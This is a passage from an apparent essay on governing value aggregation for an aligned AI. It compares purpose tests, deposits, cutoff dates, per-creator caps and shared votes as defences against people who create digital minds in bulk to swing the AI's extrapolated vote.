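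Fines and bans on further production punish whoever made the decision, but the creator may be bankrupt, abroad or dead by the time anyone proves the case. If the creators are earlier copies devoted to the same cause, personal punishment may not deter them. Exclusion works even if nobody can find the founder, but the burden falls entirely on minds that did nothing wrong. Anything harsher, such as deleting the minds, would harm them further without taking anything more from the founder, because an excluded mind already adds nothing to V.

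A deposit could make sanctions on creators more reliable. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect societies would then limit reproduction, perhaps by making prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. A screening law could adapt this idea by holding a deposit for each new mind until the creator's records passed inspection.

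At $500 a mind, the companion firm would have to deposit $50 million before it started 100,000 companions, and it could not escape the penalty by going bankrupt. But the hospital network would have to deposit $25 million for its 50,000 nurses, so the rule would favour rich creators over poor ones. Any forfeited money should go towards supporting the minds, because a creator that has lost its deposit may abandon them.

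Raising the chance of detection may be easier than raising the penalty. Evidence of purpose mostly comes from insiders, and the Illinois Act protects certain employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. It would not protect an engineer who revealed only that the companion firm's directors were creating minds for their votes. A purpose test would need its own protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps a reward.

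### Rules that need less evidence

Much of this enforcement system exists to establish what a creator wanted or what a mind descends from. Other rules would depend on facts that are easier to prove, but they would be unfair to a different set of people.

| Rule | What the screener must verify | How people could evade it | Whom it wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | Who chose the minds' number, values and timing, and why | Hide the motive behind a business case or intermediaries | Minds that pay for a maker's motive, and innocent minds whose makers look suspicious |
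| Lineage test | What a mind descends from, and how closely | Commission unrelated minds or disguise their descent | Innocent relatives, such as the hospital's nurses |
| Fixed date | That the mind existed on the date | Make minds early, backdate them or alter existing members | Everyone who came into existence later |
| Cap per creator | Who made the mind, and how many others they made | Spread the work among many creators | Minds whose innocent makers made many others |
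| Shared vote | Which mind the copy came from, and who copied it | Pass a copy off as a new mind | Copies that have become different people, and anyone copied against their will |

With a fixed cutoff date, the AI counts only minds that existed on that day. A future date encourages people to make more minds before it arrives, as the twelve-month wait for new freemen could have done. Nobody can do this if the date has already passed when it is announced. If the authorities had chosen a day before the companion firm began production, V would have stayed at 48% and no one would have needed to read the directors' messages. An independent body could confirm which digital minds existed on the chosen day if it already held a dated hash of each mind's state.

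But digital members can change after the chosen date. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could directly reprogram a digital mind's goals. A manipulator who can't add members might hack or buy existing ones and give them V. The AI could use each mind's saved state from that date, but it would then ignore whatever the mind had honestly learned since. The rule would also need to specify which copy keeps the place if a member is copied later.

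A fixed cutoff date excludes every mind created later, including a human child born the next day. Exempting human children would mean treating similar digital minds differently because of their origin. Shulman and Bostrom urge anyone tempted to defend special privileges for humans to ask whether the position resembles a doctrine of racial supremacy. The exclusion would be less serious if the existing members' extrapolated values led the AI to protect newcomers or admit them later, as Yudkowsky hoped, but the newcomers would have no say in that decision.

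A cap per creator is less restrictive, since it admits new minds up to a limit. Shulman and Bostrom mention reproduction quotas as another possible response to the baby machine. If each creator could add at most 100 minds to the base, the companion firm could no longer deliver a majority alone. A movement would need 401 creators, because V needs more than 40,000 extra votes. But if registered companies count as creators, a movement could set up 401 of them mostly by filing paperwork, and the screener would again have to trace intermediaries.

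Giving the allowance only to humans would stop that, but not an organised campaign. Suppose each of the 1,000,000 humans may add one mind. If 48,000 supporters of V do so and nobody else does, V has 528,000 votes out of 1,048,000, or 50.4%. The cap limits a single rich founder but still leaves a disciplined movement with an advantage, much as high turnout does in an ordinary election. The hospital would also have only 100 places for its 50,000 nurses. The nurses could share the places, at 0.002 of a vote each, but they would have so little weight only because their maker needed many nurses.

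Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, to prevent contests between "voting-clones", someone who duplicates themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. A rule like this would keep V at 48.1% however often the 1,000 admitted companions copied themselves.

Shulman and Bostrom defend such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans who had the same powers of reproduction. Sharing a vote does fairly well on this test. If a man could make a thousand duplicates of himself the night before an election, few people would want each duplicate to have its own vote. A permanent cutoff date does badly, because hardly anyone would accept that a person born a day after it could never vote.

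The suggestion covers minds that copy themselves and is much harder to apply to a company. The companion firm has no vote to share. If its five directors had to share theirs with 100,000 companions, each companion would have about 0.00005 of a vote, which is close to exclusion. For the companions to share a vote among themselves, the first one would need a vote of its own, and the screener would have to decide whether it deserved one. A manipulator could also make each companion different enough to claim it was a new mind rather than a copy, and the screener would again face the problem of measuring kinship.

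Sharing also gives people a new way to attack an opponent. If somebody steals the state of a mind that opposes V and runs 999 copies of it, a simple sharing rule leaves the victim with a thousandth of a vote. The rule should therefore take the copies' share from whoever made them and leave the victim's vote alone. To apply this rule, the screener must find out who made the copies and whether the original agreed.
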